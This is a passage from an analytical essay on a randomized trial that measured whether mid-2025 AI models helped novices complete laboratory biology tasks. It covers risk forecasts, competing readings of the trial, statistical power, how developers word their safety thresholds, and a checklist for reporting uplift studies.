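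Forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found more uplift. If 25% of people finished with the models and 5% without them, a fivefold gain, the median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, the median would be 1.3%. Both estimates imply that each additional percentage point of completion adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk. At that rate, doubling completion from 6.6% would add about 0.13 points of risk, and doubling it from 0.1% would add 0.002.

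These figures are opinions, and forecasters may have taken high success in the laboratory as a sign that models would also help with planning or acquiring materials. They are still useful for setting a threshold because they connect a trial result to the harm the decision is about. A fivefold uplift increases the estimated risk only about twofold, perhaps because much of that risk comes from accidents and people who already have training.

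After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of the model arm to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. If they are right, repeats of the same size would probably be inconclusive too. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% would take about 700 people per arm, according to the formula used to plan the original trial.

### Competing readings of the trial

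Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". The first claim depends on whether "substantially" refers to percentage points or to a ratio. The second relies mostly on exploratory analyses, so the cautious "associated with" is appropriate. Hong and colleagues also offer their upper limit for a typical task, 2.6-fold, as an empirical baseline for policy, but warn against using the results to estimate the worst case.

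Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in the METR essay that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, but that trials like this cannot be the only basis for judging risk. His main reason is that a trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well participants use it. For example, 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image, although the models could examine photographs of an experiment. Developers could also later make a model more useful by building tools on top of it.

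The trial gives limited evidence on whether better use would have helped. People in the model arm who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), but the interval includes a large benefit. The trial also did not randomly assign how much people used the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching.

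In Hindustan Times, Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, says the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Righetti says in the same article that the successes of the few novices who finished should not be dismissed. These views are compatible because Torres is talking about uplift and Righetti about the starting rate, which matters for risk even if AI doesn't raise it.

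Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says that people with advanced biology degrees may be more likely to benefit from AI. They can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. They already pass more of the steps, so help at one step adds more to their completion rate. Some past attackers had such training, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. If experts benefit first, a study of novices would also detect the risk late.

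The usual reply is that there are many more novices than trained biologists. The number of extra successes is the number of people who attempt the task multiplied by the gain in their success rate. If a thousand times as many novices as biologists made an attempt, a gain of 0.03 percentage points among novices, which no feasible trial could detect, would add as many successes as a gain of 30 points among biologists.

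The trial cannot settle the dispute because everyone in it was a novice. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect on cell culture (P = 0.27), but experience varied little among the participants. Trained people differ from each other much more, which makes small trial arms hard to compare. One solution is to have each person do two matched tasks in random order, one with the tool and one without.

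Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND expect that studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift. The possible gain can be roughly estimated from their recoded data. Perfect help with choosing materials and method might have raised cloning successes in the model arm from 12 to about 25. Four of the 12 finished all the core tasks, and the same share of 25 would be about eight people, or 11% of the arm. That is 1.6 times the rate in the internet arm, but only four percentage points higher. The figure would be higher if better models also helped with the other tasks, and lower if the extra 13 participants were weaker than the original 12.

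Outside researchers have mostly repeated the trial's own interpretation. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, adds that uplift studies are too slow and expensive to replace tests of the models themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts the trial with the 4.16-fold result for computer-based tasks and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. However, the two studies measured different things.

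### What would change the verdict

Based on the trial's results, mid-2025 models probably did not add 15 percentage points to novices' completion under these conditions, and a doubling is unlikely but possible. A second trial with identical counts would bring the upper limit for the ratio to just under 2, narrowly excluding a doubling. A second trial with ten finishers in the model arm and five in the internet arm would favour a doubling over no effect by about 2.5 to 1, roughly cancelling the evidence from the first.

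Combining two trials in this way makes sense only if they test similar models. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have published results by November 2026. Active Site planned a follow-up for later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. Torres has noticed that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences, which is a reason to expect more uplift, though not a measurement of it.

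Four new frontier models appeared in the six months it took to publish the 2025 results. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. He says most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. However, splitting the same group between more models would leave fewer participants who complete the task in each comparison.

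### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish policies describing the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, one of which is biological and chemical capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the "High" threshold for this area, which a model reaches if it provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice.

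Anthropic has revised its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) several times. Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them.

Neither threshold defines "meaningful" or "significantly" numerically, or specifies whether researchers should measure completion or progress through the steps. OpenAI's wording fits completion better, because the help has to enable people to create a threat. On that reading, a trial in which four people finished with the models and five finished without them gives no sign that the threshold was crossed. Anthropic's earlier wording leaves more room for evidence from individual steps, because help that gets people further or saves them time could count as significant.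 That wording also includes deployment, which the Active Site trial did not test.

OpenAI defines uplift relative to a 2021 baseline. The trial's internet arm had no chatbots, but it did have videos and websites published since then. If those made the work easier, the trial would understate uplift under that definition.

Both policies are changing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes reviewing safety before a model advances to each new stage and using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. A safety case could use both completion rates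 and step scores, as long as the company says in advance how large a gain in completion would matter and what it would do if only the step scores rose.

### A reporting checklist

A report of an uplift study should include:

- the decision it is meant to inform, the people whose success matters, and what the tool is compared with
- the smallest effect that would matter, in points and as a ratio, and the date when the researchers set it
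- the number of people assigned to each arm and the number who finished, with intervals for both the difference and the ratio
- the number in each arm who reached each step, out of everyone assigned, with any changes to the criteria and when the researchers made them
- which analyses the researchers planned before seeing the results
- the time, attempts, materials and outside help that participants had, and whether they had to carry the product of one task into the next
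- the versions of the tool, the training participants received and how much they used it
- any forecasts made before the results, and the result that would change the conclusion
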